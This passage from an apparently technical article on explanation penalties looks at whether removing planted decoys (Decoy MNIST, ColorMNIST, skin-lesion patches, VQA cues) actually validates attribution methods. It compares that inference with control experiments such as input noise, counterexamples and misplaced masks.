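| Penalty | Decoy MNIST | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 97.2% | 31.0% |
| Input gradients | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Expected Gradients | 97.8% | 10.0% |

On Decoy MNIST, every penalty removed most or all of the decoy's effect. The methods differed by one or two percentage points, about as much as results varied between runs, and the researchers treat them as roughly equal. They chose λ by accuracy on the randomized test set, which a developer unaware of the decoy would not have.

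ColorMNIST required another way of choosing the feature groups, because color and shape occupy the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues reasoned that a single pixel shows a digit's color but not its shape, while a group of pixels can show a shape. They therefore penalized the β of individual pixels, which required no image annotations. They sampled these pixels, favoring positions that digits cover more often.

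CDEP was the only penalty to lift accuracy above 10%, the level of random guessing. Rieger and colleagues report that Expected Gradients reached 10.0% only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network give the same prediction for every image, so that score does not indicate partial success.

The 31.0% is an average over thirty runs, and an early version of the paper gives 25.5% over five. Even 31.0% is far below the 99.0% that the same architecture reached on Decoy MNIST, so CDEP only partly removed the network's reliance on color. Accuracy alone does not show how much of the remaining error comes from following color and how much from recognizing shapes badly, but testing the network on gray digits would help.

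The removal may have been incomplete because the penalty applied to single pixels. A group of pixels shows color as well as shape, so a network can still use color by combining many pixels. In the example of the unit that adds up redness, each pixel has a β of 0.97 while the unit's output is 97, so penalizing one pixel at a time acts on about 1% of the response to color.

Accuracy rose as Rieger and colleagues increased λ, and they take this to imply that CDEP "meaningfully captured" the bias toward color. The rise is good evidence that the penalty, rather than chance, caused the improvement, but weaker evidence that β correctly describes how much color contributed to any given prediction. The researchers already knew that color was the misleading cue and that single pixels carry little other information, so any penalty that makes the network less responsive to isolated colored pixels could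 help. For example, they could penalize the network's output for an image that is black except for one colored pixel, which requires no decomposition of a prediction.

The failure of the gradient penalty is similarly hard to interpret. The gradient at a digit pixel reflects how the network uses that pixel in its actual surroundings, including to recognize the digit's shape, so suppressing the gradient can discourage the network from using shape as well as color. The input gradient could therefore describe the network correctly and still be a poor tool for this task. But poor targeting cannot fully explain the failure of Expected Gradients. The researchers also penalized differences between its scores for the red, green and blue channels, which addresses color more directly, and accuracy still did not exceed 10%.

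Singh, Ha and Yu later presented the ColorMNIST experiment under the heading "Towards reality check". This description is more cautious, since they use "reality check" to mean a test of whether an interpretation faithfully captures some aspect of reality.

### Text and skin lesions

CDEP raised accuracy from 56.6% to 75.4% on film reviews with planted words. It also raised accuracy when the cue was the choice between "the" and "a" (57.8% to 68.2%) or between "he" and "she" (64.2% to 78.0%). Rieger and colleagues also applied CDEP to COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, but they aimed for parity between Black and white defendants, so that experiment does not test decoy removal.

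Their most realistic experiment used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, 19,372 of them benign. About half of the benign images contain a brightly colored patch, such as a band-aid, and none of the malignant ones do. Nobody planted the patches for the experiment, but they act as decoys because a network can use them to recognize benign images. The researchers made the masks with a program that divides each image into segments and selects those whose color differs strongly from typical light skin. They used a network pre-trained on everyday photographs and trained only its last, fully connected layers.

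The table shows the probability that the network ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, patched images excluded | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| No penalty, all images | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Input gradients | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The test images without patches are more informative than the full test set, where a patch still indicates a benign lesion and a network can therefore benefit from relying on patches.

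CDEP had the best result on both sets, but the patches seem to have done little damage. Excluding them from training improved the result by only 0.01. By the check that Idahl and colleagues recommend, such a small gap makes it doubtful that there was much harmful reliance to remove. The penalized network also outperformed the network that never saw a patch, but some of that lead may come from having about twice as many benign images to learn from.

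The network did much worse with the gradient penalty than with no penalty. Rieger and colleagues read this as "implying that penalizing gradients is not helpful in penalizing higher-order features", meaning features formed by several pixels. But the swatch in Decoy MNIST also consists of several pixels, and there the gradient penalty scored 99.0%, slightly more than CDEP. The comparison was also uneven, because memory limits forced the researchers to train the gradient version with small batches and a low learning rate. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) later reported that the gradient penalty again scored higher than CDEP on Decoy FashionMNIST, 89.4% to 76.7%.

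Rieger and colleagues also inspected the lesion classifiers with Grad-CAM, which the penalty did not use. After training with CDEP, the heat maps gave the patches less importance wherever they appeared in the image. The maps also suggested that the networks trained with and without CDEP had both learned to use rulers in the images as a cue, which the researchers had not penalized. Doctors often photograph a lesion next to a ruler after diagnosing cancer, and in a rough count 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones contained some kind of measuring tool.

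## The argument from a removed decoy to a valid attribution

Contextual decomposition and input gradients can disagree about the same unit, and when they do, they can't both be correct measures of how much the model relies on it. Yet on Decoy MNIST, penalizing either one removed the decoy's effect. To treat recovered accuracy as evidence for an attribution method, we therefore need an argument that the penalty would not have worked if the method's scores were wrong.

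### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The network trained without a penalty relies on the decoy.
2. Training with the explanation penalty lowers the attribution on the decoy.
3. Accuracy on the randomized test set recovers.
4. This recovery would be unlikely unless the attribution tracked the network's reliance on the decoy.
5. Therefore, the attribution is faithful.

Experiments can establish the first three premises. Ross and colleagues showed reliance on the decoy through the fall in accuracy from 96% to 55%. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use a measure called the spurious score. They plant a signal that goes with one class, add it to images that the network assigns to other classes, and count how often the prediction switches to the signal's class. On Decoy MNIST, this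 would mean giving a 7 the swatch of a 3 and checking whether the network predicts 3. The spurious score is more specific than a fall in accuracy because it shows whether the swatch switches predictions to its own class, not just whether it causes errors.

The penalty is part of the training loss, so its value shows whether the attribution on the decoy has fallen, at least on the training images. The randomized test set measures the recovery, which was complete or nearly complete on Decoy MNIST but at best partial on ColorMNIST.

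The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, which is about what would have happened with an unfaithful attribution. An experiment with a single attribution method cannot show this. The reasoning of Ross and colleagues does not establish the premise either, because it covers only faithful explanations and leaves open how often constraining an unfaithful one also changes the network's behavior.

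### How wrong scores can remove a decoy

A penalty can reduce a model's reliance on a decoy even when the attribution method is wrong about other features. Suppose a linear model's output is 2a + b, where a is a decoy and b is a relevant feature. The gradients are 2 and 1, and because the model is linear, they describe its reliance exactly. An invented score that equals the gradient for a and ten times the gradient for b gives 2 and 10, so it wrongly ranks b above a. But the mask covers only a, so penalizing this score pushes the weight of a toward zero just as penalizing the true gradients would.

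Scores outside the mask never enter the loss. Inside the mask, multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as changing λ. For the penalty to work, the score mainly has to fall to zero when the network stops using the decoy, whereas a faithful attribution has to be right about every feature, however much the network relies on it.

Many attributions meet the weaker requirement. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalized attributions to a direction in a network's internal activations instead of to pixels. They considered several kinds, including gradients, Integrated Gradients and the change in output after adding noise or swapping in a value from another example. They proved that if the output depends linearly on the activations, all of these are zero exactly when the output does not depend on the chosen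 direction.

They then tested such penalties on a version of Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In their 2,066 training images, the background always matched the type of bird. The test set showed every bird on both backgrounds. Without a penalty, accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 51.6%. When they trained the whole network and applied the penalty at its last layer, this figure rose to between 93% and 97.7% with every kind of attribution.

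Recovery therefore differed little between these attributions. But all of them are reasonable measures of the same dependence, so the experiment does not show how often a badly unfaithful attribution would succeed. The researchers also supplied images of 64 birds, each on both backgrounds, to locate the direction that encodes the background. These pairs, like a mask, specified what to ignore during training.

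### Four conclusions and the evidence they need

The word "valid" can stand for at least four claims about an attribution method, and each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The attribution is a good training signal | Better accuracy on the randomized test set than the same network reaches with λ = 0 |
| A high score on the original network indicates reliance | High scores for networks that verifiably use the feature, and low scores for networks that verifiably do not |
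| A low score on the penalized network shows that reliance is gone | Direct changes to the decoy, over its full range, in many networks with low scores |
| The attribution can be trusted on features nobody planted | Tests in which the people reading the maps do not know what to look for |

The two networks that Ross and colleagues trained on Decoy MNIST differed only in the penalty, so the result is evidence of a good training signal. Testing whether the attribution contributed anything beyond the mask requires a comparison with a method that uses the mask without an attribution.

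To show that a high score indicates reliance, researchers also need networks that do not use the decoy. Adebayo and colleagues trained both kinds on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Their planted signals were a hospital tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on a signal if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as relying on none if the score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then compared the two kinds of network's attribution maps on images that contained the signal.

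The researchers tested four attribution methods, including input gradients and Integrated Gradients. These methods could detect a visible signal such as the tag when the researchers knew what it was, but they were less effective at detecting the blur. They also produced false alarms, highlighting the signal in networks that did not rely on it. A method with this fault could still perform well on Decoy MNIST, because the original network does use the swatch, so a map that highlights it is correct.

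The penalized network cannot serve as the missing comparison, because training directly lowered its attribution on the swatch. A better choice would be a network trained, without the penalty, on images whose swatches have random shades. Random shades would not help the network predict the label, and if a spurious-score test confirmed that it ignored the swatches, a faithful map should give them low scores.

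A method's success as a training signal is also an unreliable guide to its success as a detector, because detecting a feature and removing its influence can call for different tools. In a Waterbirds experiment, Fel and colleagues left the pre-trained network unchanged and trained only the classifier on top of it. Penalizing the average difference between water and land images gave about 90% accuracy in the worst group. Penalizing the direction learned by a classifier that detects the background gave about 80%, even though both came from the same balanced set of images.

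Recovery on the randomized test set shows that one particular network has stopped depending on the swatch. This is easy to confuse with the broader claim that a low score means a network doesn't rely on the decoy. To conclude that low scores can replace the test, researchers would have to collect many networks with equally low scores and find that none of them used the decoy. Fel and colleagues caution that a lower training penalty does not establish that the unwanted behavior is gone, and Heo and colleagues give a two-feature example in which the gradient is zero at every training point but the decision boundary still varies with the irrelevant feature.

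The evidence least supports trusting the attribution on features nobody planted. Researchers using Decoy MNIST knew the decoy in advance, unlike a developer looking for an unknown shortcut. The find-another-explanation procedure is closer to the developer's situation, but every image still contains the decoy.

Adebayo and colleagues tested the harder situation by comparing maps from networks that relied on the planted signal with maps from networks that did not, using ordinary images without the signal. If the two sets of maps look alike, a developer can't use them to detect the reliance. None of the methods could conclusively detect it in this setting. The researchers also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for deployment, and told only one group about possible spurious signals. No explanation method helped the uninformed group detect the problem. In the informed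 group, only a method that scores concepts chosen by the user showed evidence of helping, and only when the signal was visible. The attribution maps did not help either group.

### What one success is worth

Probabilities make the role of the fourth premise easier to see. The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a faithful and an unfaithful attribution are equally likely at the outset, and that a penalty on a faithful one restores accuracy with probability 0.95. If a penalty on an unfaithful one does so with probability 0.80, the probability that the attribution is faithful after a recovery is

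0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

A success raises the probability that the attribution is faithful from 50% to only 54%. A failure lowers it much more, to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%. The table varies only the probability that an unfaithful attribution succeeds.

| Chance of recovery with an unfaithful attribution | Probability of faithfulness after recovery | Probability of faithfulness after failure |
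|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 5% |

Test accuracy does not affect which row applies. A recovery to 99% instead of 97% is little evidence of faithfulness if penalizing unfaithful attributions restores accuracy just as well. To find the right row, researchers have to penalize attributions known to be unfaithful and record how often the decoy disappears.

With the numbers in the first row, ten independent successes would raise the probability to 85%. Successes on ten datasets that all have swatches in the corners are not independent and would raise it less, because an unfaithful attribution that removes one such decoy will probably remove the others too.

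The figures for failure hold only if nothing else can cause a failure. Suppose a badly chosen λ makes half of all runs fail, whichever attribution the researchers penalize. With the other numbers from the first row, a failure then lowers the probability that the attribution is valid only from 50% to 47%.

### Scoring pixels by the size of their weights

A thought experiment shows how an attribution can succeed on Decoy MNIST without explaining any prediction. Take a fully connected network like that of Ross and colleagues, whose first layer connects each of the 784 pixels to 50 units. Let W_ji be the weight from pixel i to unit j, and score each pixel by the overall size of its weights:

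aᵢ = √(Σ_j W_ji²).

With a mask on all four corners of every image, the explanation penalty becomes

λ · Σᵢ aᵢ² = λ · Σᵢ Σ_j W_ji²,

where i runs over the 64 corner pixels. This is weight decay applied to 3,200 particular weights. As λ grows, those weights shrink toward zero, and the first layer receives less and less information from the corners. Once they are zero, no swatch of any shade can affect the output.

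Ignoring the corners removes almost no information besides the decoy, because MNIST digits fit into a 20×20 pixel box near the middle of the 28×28 image and the corners are nearly always blank. Accuracy on the randomized test set should therefore return to about the level of a network trained without the decoy. A large λ would not force the network to guess. If a classifier ignores the corners, setting its corner weights to zero leaves its outputs unchanged, so a very accurate classifier can have a penalty of zero.

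The score is useless for explaining individual predictions because it gives the same map for every image, wherever the swatch is and whether or not the network classifies the image correctly. For example, it could not show why the network misclassified a particular 7 as a 3. A high score also doesn't establish that the network relies on a pixel, because the pixel may have large weights to units that have no effect on later layers. Ross and colleagues object to using a single mask for all examples because it assumes that a feature is equally important in every example, while in a nonlinear network many features matter only in certain contexts. The same objection applies to a single set of scores.

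Weight size would still be a good training signal here. A score of exactly zero would prove that the network ignores the pixel, since no other path leads from the pixel to the output. The four premises and the conclusion that the score explains the network's predictions can't all be true of weight size. For corner swatches, the false premise is that recovery is unlikely without faithfulness.

The example depends on the decoy being simple. Rieger and colleagues note that the patches in Decoy MNIST always appear in the corners and are not entangled with any other feature. On ColorMNIST, removing the weights of the colored pixels would also make the digit invisible. The dataset of Heo and colleagues has the same problem, since the decoy can fill either half of the image. A convolutional network applies the same filter weights across the image, so none of its first-layer weights belong to the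 corners alone. Removing a decoy under these conditions is better evidence for an attribution, because fewer crude scores could also remove it.

### The case for the inference

Defenders of the inference can point out that the penalty affects the network only through the attribution. For a squared penalty, its derivative with respect to a network parameter θ is

2λ · Σᵢ mᵢ · aᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂θ.

The penalty directly changes only the parameters that the attribution depends on. Scoring the swatch by the size of the last layer's biases, for example, would leave the connections from the swatch untouched and should not remove the decoy. Removing the decoy is therefore evidence that the attribution depends on the parts of the network through which the decoy acts. But a score based on weight size also passes this test, so an attribution can depend on those parts without explaining each prediction.

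Even unrelated information can sometimes help a model. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) studied networks that answer questions about images, and found that training them to focus on random regions improved accuracy as much as using regions people had marked.

Another argument is that many developers want explanations that help them repair a model. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes explanations as a way to both understand and control a model. An early example is EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows how much each word contributes to a decision. Users can raise or lower a word's importance, which directly adjusts the model's weights. The system helped them adapt the classifier more quickly.

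In EluciDebug, the inference from control to understanding is strong because the classifier is simple enough for the explanation to show the same quantities that users edit. In a deep network, an attribution is a summary computed from many parameters, and training can lower its value in several ways. Teso and colleagues review design principles that list faithfulness and actionability separately. An explanation can meet one without the other, as a score based on weight size does.

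There is some evidence that more faithful attribution methods are also better at revealing shortcuts. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) compares attribution methods on a model with a known spurious correlation, using its own faithfulness tests, called trend tests, and checks whether the results agree with how well the methods help to reveal the correlation. In the trend tests, a variant of Integrated Gradients looked most promising for this purpose, and the researchers concluded that the tests can help users choose an explanation method. However, the experiment did not train a network to lower its attributions.

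Explanation penalties also have an advantage over tests with human users, because the training procedure has to use the attribution. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports that people judging whether a model was defective relied mainly on its predictions, even when they had attribution maps, so their success may have little to do with the maps. However, removing a decoy tests a method only on spurious correlations. The same study treats these, mislabeled training examples, reset weights and unfamiliar inputs as separate bugs, since a method that helps with one may not help with another.

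Researchers now apply similar reasoning to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a language model's internal activations into many features called latents. One test in the benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) starts with a classifier trained on data in which, for example, profession coincides with gender. The test switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. According to the benchmark's description, this accuracy "indicates SAE quality", because a good autoencoder should represent gender and profession separately.

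Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked this test on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 autoencoders and added a perfect one, which returned the exact values of the 4,096 most frequent features. When the test switched off ten latents, the usual setting, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with how closely the trained autoencoders' features matched the true ones, but the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test switched off 500 latents, autoencoders whose features matched the true ones more closely tended to score worse (a rank correlation of −0.64).

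This test removes features after training instead of penalizing them during training, so its error rates do not carry over to Decoy MNIST. But unlike in the decoy experiments, the right answer is known independently, so Chanin could measure how closely success at repair matched the quality of the explanation. The match depended on how many latents the test removed.

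## Removing the decoy without an attribution

On Decoy MNIST, the training procedure receives a mask marking the decoy's location before it computes any attribution scores. If the same mask removes the decoy equally well without an attribution, the recovered accuracy is weak evidence that the attribution was right.

### Noise on the masked pixels

A simple way to use a mask without an attribution is to add random noise to the masked pixels during training and keep the label unchanged. When the noise is small, this is closely related to penalizing the input gradient.

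Let f(x) be an output of the network, m the mask, and ε a set of independent random numbers, one per pixel, with mean 0 and variance σ². The product m⊙ε multiplies the noise by the mask pixel by pixel, so it changes only the masked pixels. For small noise,

f(x + m⊙ε) − f(x) ≈ Σᵢ mᵢ εᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Squaring the right-hand side produces products εᵢεⱼ, which average σ² when i = j and zero otherwise. The average squared change in the output is therefore

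E[(f(x + m⊙ε) − f(x))²] ≈ σ² Σᵢ (mᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ)² = σ²‖m⊙∇f(x)‖².

This is a gradient penalty of strength σ². If f is the sum of the log probabilities, it equals Ross and colleagues' penalty with λ = σ². Engineers could estimate that penalty without computing input gradients, by running the network with and without noise on the swatch and squaring the difference between the outputs.

Ordinary training with noise is slightly different, because it measures the prediction error on the noisy image instead of the change in the output. With a squared error and a target y, the average error is

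E[(f(x + m⊙ε) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖m⊙∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y) Σᵢ mᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ².

The last term contains second derivatives and can be negative. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that we can ignore it during training. The optimal f outputs the average target for each input, up to a correction of order σ². The difference f(x) − y therefore averages out to order σ², so the whole term is of order σ⁴ and only the gradient penalty remains. Bishop's noise covers every input feature, but the same steps work when a mask restricts it to some of them.

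The idea is slightly older. Bishop credits A. R. Webb with the version that includes second derivatives. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, had also described training with noise as approximately equivalent to a smoothing penalty. They point out that training with noise requires presenting the examples many more times, because the network has to average over the noise. A gradient penalty avoids this averaging, so the gradient can help training even if the mask supplies all the information about the decoy.

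### Where the equivalence ends

Bishop's result holds when the noise is small, the dataset is large and the network is flexible enough to approach the average target everywhere. Even then, noise and the penalty of Ross and colleagues weight the training examples differently. For a two-class classifier, let z be the log-odds and p the probability of the predicted class. With cross-entropy, noise adds about ½σ²·p(1−p)·‖m⊙∇z‖² to the loss, while the penalty adds λ(1−2p)²·‖m⊙∇z‖². The table gives the factors that depend on p.

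| Probability of the predicted class | Noise, ½p(1−p) | Gradient penalty, (1−2p)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.96 |

Unlike the gradient penalty, training on slightly perturbed decoys mainly affects examples the model is uncertain about. The two methods are therefore alike only in that both discourage sensitivity to small changes in the swatch.

Small noise also leaves the swatch readable. The shades of neighboring digits differ by 25. If each of the 16 pixels receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 25, the standard deviation of their average is only about 6, because the noise partly cancels. About 95% of the time, the average is still closest to the correct digit's shade.

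Heo and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression. In their example, D irrelevant features all equal the target, while one relevant feature equals the target plus random variation with variance 1/K. Training with noise of variance 1 added to the irrelevant features leaves them with a combined weight of D/(D + K). With K = 16, this combined weight is 50% for 16 irrelevant features and 96% for 392, which is half the pixels of an MNIST image.

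In this linear example, a gradient penalty with λ = 1 would produce exactly the same weights as the noise. The noise's weakness is therefore its limited strength, and λ is easier to raise. Heo and colleagues tried values of λ up to 1000, but noise with a standard deviation of at most 2 (a variance of 4). This may partly explain why noise did much worse than the gradient penalty on their half-image decoy (29.5% against 72.5%).

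They also compared the methods on photographs. One dataset shows healthy and diseased plant leaves, and the mask covers the background, where the nutrient solution can reveal the label. The other contains the skin lesions with colored patches. The table gives average accuracy and accuracy on the worst group of test images. The method in the last row searches for the change to the masked pixels that most increases the prediction error.

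| Training | Leaves, average | Leaves, worst group | Skin, average | Skin, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 71.3% | 54.8% | 77.3% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.4% | 68.2% | 76.4% | 60.2% |
| Random noise | 76.3% | 64.5% | 77.1% | 55.2% |
| Worst-case change | 79.8% | 78.5% | 78.7% | 64.4% |

Random noise helped on the leaf images, perhaps because small disturbances destroy the misleading patterns in the background, as Heo and colleagues suggest. It did not help on the skin images, although accuracy for the worst group varied by about seven points between runs. The search for worst-case changes had the highest accuracy in every column. It uses the mask and follows the gradient of the prediction error, but its loss contains no attribution.

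### Counterexamples

A more direct method is to replace the decoy. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a system called CAIPI, which shows a user an example, the classifier's prediction and a LIME explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant part. The system then adds counterexamples to the training data, which are copies of the example with the marked part changed and the label kept the same.

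The new values can be random, chosen from a list of alternatives, or copied from another training example of the same class. Copying would fail on Decoy MNIST, where all images of a digit have a swatch of the same shade, but random values break the link between swatch and label.

This works for a simple reason in a linear classifier with output w₁a + w₂b, where a is relevant and b is the decoy. If two copies of an input differ only in the decoy, with values b and b′, and training gives them the same output, then w₂(b − b′) = 0, so w₂ is zero. Because w₂ is also the gradient of the output with respect to the decoy, training on counterexamples can reduce that gradient to zero without anyone computing it.

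Teso and Kersting tested this on Decoy FashionMNIST with the same kind of fully connected network that Ross and colleagues used. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) gives the full results.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 97% | 48% |
| One counterexample per image | 93% | 82% |
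| Three per image | 92% | 85% |
| Five per image | 92% | 85% |
| Gradient penalty | 89% | 85% |

Adding one copy of each image weakens the link between shade and label but does not remove it, because the original images remain in the training data. If each copy gets one of the ten shades at random, then with one copy per original the shade still matches the label in 55% of the images, and with five copies it matches in 25%.

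On Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues report 98.9% accuracy with counterexamples and 98.8% with the gradient penalty, about the same as for a network that never saw the decoy. On Decoy FashionMNIST, their network reached 87.7% with counterexamples and 89.4% with the penalty.

The loss is ordinary cross-entropy and includes no attribution. LIME did not choose the pixels in these experiments either. A simulated user marked the decoy perfectly, and the researchers randomized the swatch in copies of every training image. These copies closely resemble the randomized test set, so the network's success there is unsurprising. The mask alone is enough to remove this decoy, so the success of a penalty that uses the same mask does not show that its attribution contributed anything.

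### Incomplete and misplaced masks

The attribution could still make better use of the mask. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* tests this on Decoy MNIST by changing the masks. An incomplete mask covers half of the swatch, a misplaced mask covers a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows, away from the swatch and the digit, and an empty mask marks nothing. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an uncorrected network.

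| Method | Correct mask | Incomplete | Misplaced | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| Grad-CAM | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +1.8 |
| Influence functions | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +1.5 |
| Contextual decomposition | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +3.5 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

With half the swatch masked, the gradient penalty kept nearly all of its benefit, while counterexamples lost two thirds of theirs. The unmasked half still shows the correct shade in every counterexample. The gradient penalty may have spread to the unmasked half because a convolutional network applies the same filters to both halves. The penalty also needed masks on only a few dozen images, considerably fewer than counterexamples needed. Training took 178 seconds with counterexamples and 492 seconds with the gradient penalty.

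These are real advantages of using the gradient, but only as a training signal.

For input gradients, the decoy's location matters. Misplacing the mask cut the gain from 19.9 points to 3.3, and the smaller gain varied by 6.4 points between runs. General smoothing of the network therefore cannot explain most of the recovery.

For contextual decomposition, masking the wrong location worked almost as well as masking the right one. The masked rectangle contains neither the decoy nor the digit, so the recovery cannot depend on correctly measuring the decoy's contribution. The researchers conclude that the method probably fails this sanity check. They used a very large λ of 1,000,000, which may have changed the network in ways unrelated to the masked pixels. Location mattered somewhat more on Decoy FashionMNIST, where the misplaced mask gave 12.2 points and the correct one gave 18.4.

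### Random regions in visual question answering

Shrestha and colleagues' experiments with random image regions are a similar control. They used VQA-CPv2, a dataset of questions about images in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training data but less common in the test data. A network can learn to guess from the question alone, and it then fails on the test data.

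Two methods, HINT and SCR, were supposed to correct this by making networks rely on the relevant parts of the image. Both supervise an input gradient, which measures how sensitive an answer's probability is to the features of each image region. HINT penalizes the network when its ranking of regions differs from a human ranking. SCR penalizes it when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

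Shrestha and colleagues trained both methods with four kinds of cue. The first came from human annotations. The second reversed the human scores, so that irrelevant regions scored highest. The other two were random scores, one set fixed throughout training and the other redrawn every epoch (one pass through the training data). The table gives mean accuracy over five runs on VQA-CPv2.

| Cues | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
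|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline network) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

Test accuracy rose by eight or nine points whatever the cues. The differences between cues were at most 0.2 points and were not statistically significant, but all the results differed significantly from the baseline. Different versions of the same method also got the same questions right or wrong at least about 90% of the time.

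Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, meaning that the extra loss kept the networks from fitting the usual answers in the training data too closely. Training accuracy fell in every version. On VQAv2, where the usual answers stay the same, accuracy on held-out questions fell from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%. The researchers then tried an extra loss that pushes all answer scores toward zero, without using image regions or gradients. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%.

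Most of the improvement came from yes/no questions, where a network scores higher once it loses its bias toward answering "no". Human and random cues gave the same overall score but different results by question type. With human cues, SCR scored 70.3% on yes/no questions and 48.0% on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number. With random cues, it scored 74.7% and 45.1%. Human cues may therefore have preserved some ability to use the image.

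They also brought the networks' sensitivities closer to the human annotations. But even with human cues, in 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the network was most sensitive to a region outside the three most relevant ones. So higher accuracy was poor evidence that the networks had started using the right regions.

This shortcut is in the question, where no image mask can mark it, so human-selected regions miss it just as random ones do. The swatch in Decoy MNIST is in the image, and moving the mask away from it removed most of the gradient penalty's benefit.

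### The reply to the random-cue experiments

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such experiments give methods like HINT and SCR little chance to help. The networks receive a list of objects from a detector instead of the raw image, and the detector often misses or misidentifies the relevant object. In their experiments on GQA, another question-answering dataset, only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them.

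The cues were also inaccurate. Researchers usually treat any object that overlaps the right area as relevant. Selecting by location alone gave an average of 5.4 objects per question, compared with 2.6 when the object's identity also had to match.

Reich and Schultz corrected the training data by adding the missing information, and restricted the test to questions whose relevant objects the detector had found. They tested HINT, SCR, AttAlign (which supervises the network's attention weights) and VisFIS (which combines several losses with altered training examples). The table gives the gain in percentage points over the same network without the method, on test data whose usual answers differ from those in training.

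| Method | Original conditions | Corrected, cues chosen by location | Corrected, cues chosen by location and identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +3.9 | +6.3 |
| AttAlign | −0.9 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.4 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| SCR | −0.3 | +1.4 | +1.8 |

More accurate cues gave larger gains for all four methods, which would not be expected from regularization alone. However, the gains for HINT and SCR were small, and there was no consistent benefit on a second dataset with less detailed annotations. Reich and Schultz compared the methods with unsupervised networks, not with networks trained on random cues, so some of each gain could still come from regularization. Their results show that correct cues can help under better conditions, but they do not explain the gains on VQA-CPv2, where wrong cues worked equally well.

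### Controls that separate the explanations

A penalty can stop a network from relying on a decoy because it regularizes the network in general, because the mask reveals the decoy's location, or because the attribution accurately measures that reliance. Each of the following controls removes one of these factors.

| Control | What a full recovery would show | Decoy studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
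| Same penalty, mask moved away from the decoy | The decoy's location was unnecessary | *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* |
| Same mask, altered training images | The attribution was unnecessary | Teso and Kersting; Friedrich and colleagues; Heo and colleagues |
| Same mask, deliberately wrong attribution | The attribution did not need to be faithful | None of these |

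A random mask is less informative than a moved one if training redraws it every epoch. Each draw of 16 random pixels has a 1 in 49 chance of including any given pixel of an MNIST image, so over many epochs the penalty approximates a weak penalty on the whole input gradient, including at the swatch. A mask that always avoids the swatch does not have this problem.

Randomly shuffling the attribution scores among the pixels repeats the first control rather than providing the third. Even with the correct mask, the penalty then sums the scores of 16 randomly chosen pixels, just as it would if the mask were shuffled instead. Likewise, swapping attribution maps between images is equivalent to swapping their masks.

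Testing the attribution method requires changing how training computes the scores. For example, researchers could keep the mask on the swatch but penalize the size of a pixel's first-layer weights, or the gradient of an arbitrary mixture of the logits. Rieger and colleagues compared penalties on several established attribution methods, but did not include a deliberately wrong one.

Testing whether an attribution map can find the decoy requires a separate experiment. In the find-another-explanation procedure, the gradient both creates the mask and appears in the penalty, so the procedure tests detection and training together. Researchers could instead use each attribution method to select pixels, then train on counterexamples with those pixels randomized. Any differences in accuracy would come from the choice of pixels alone.

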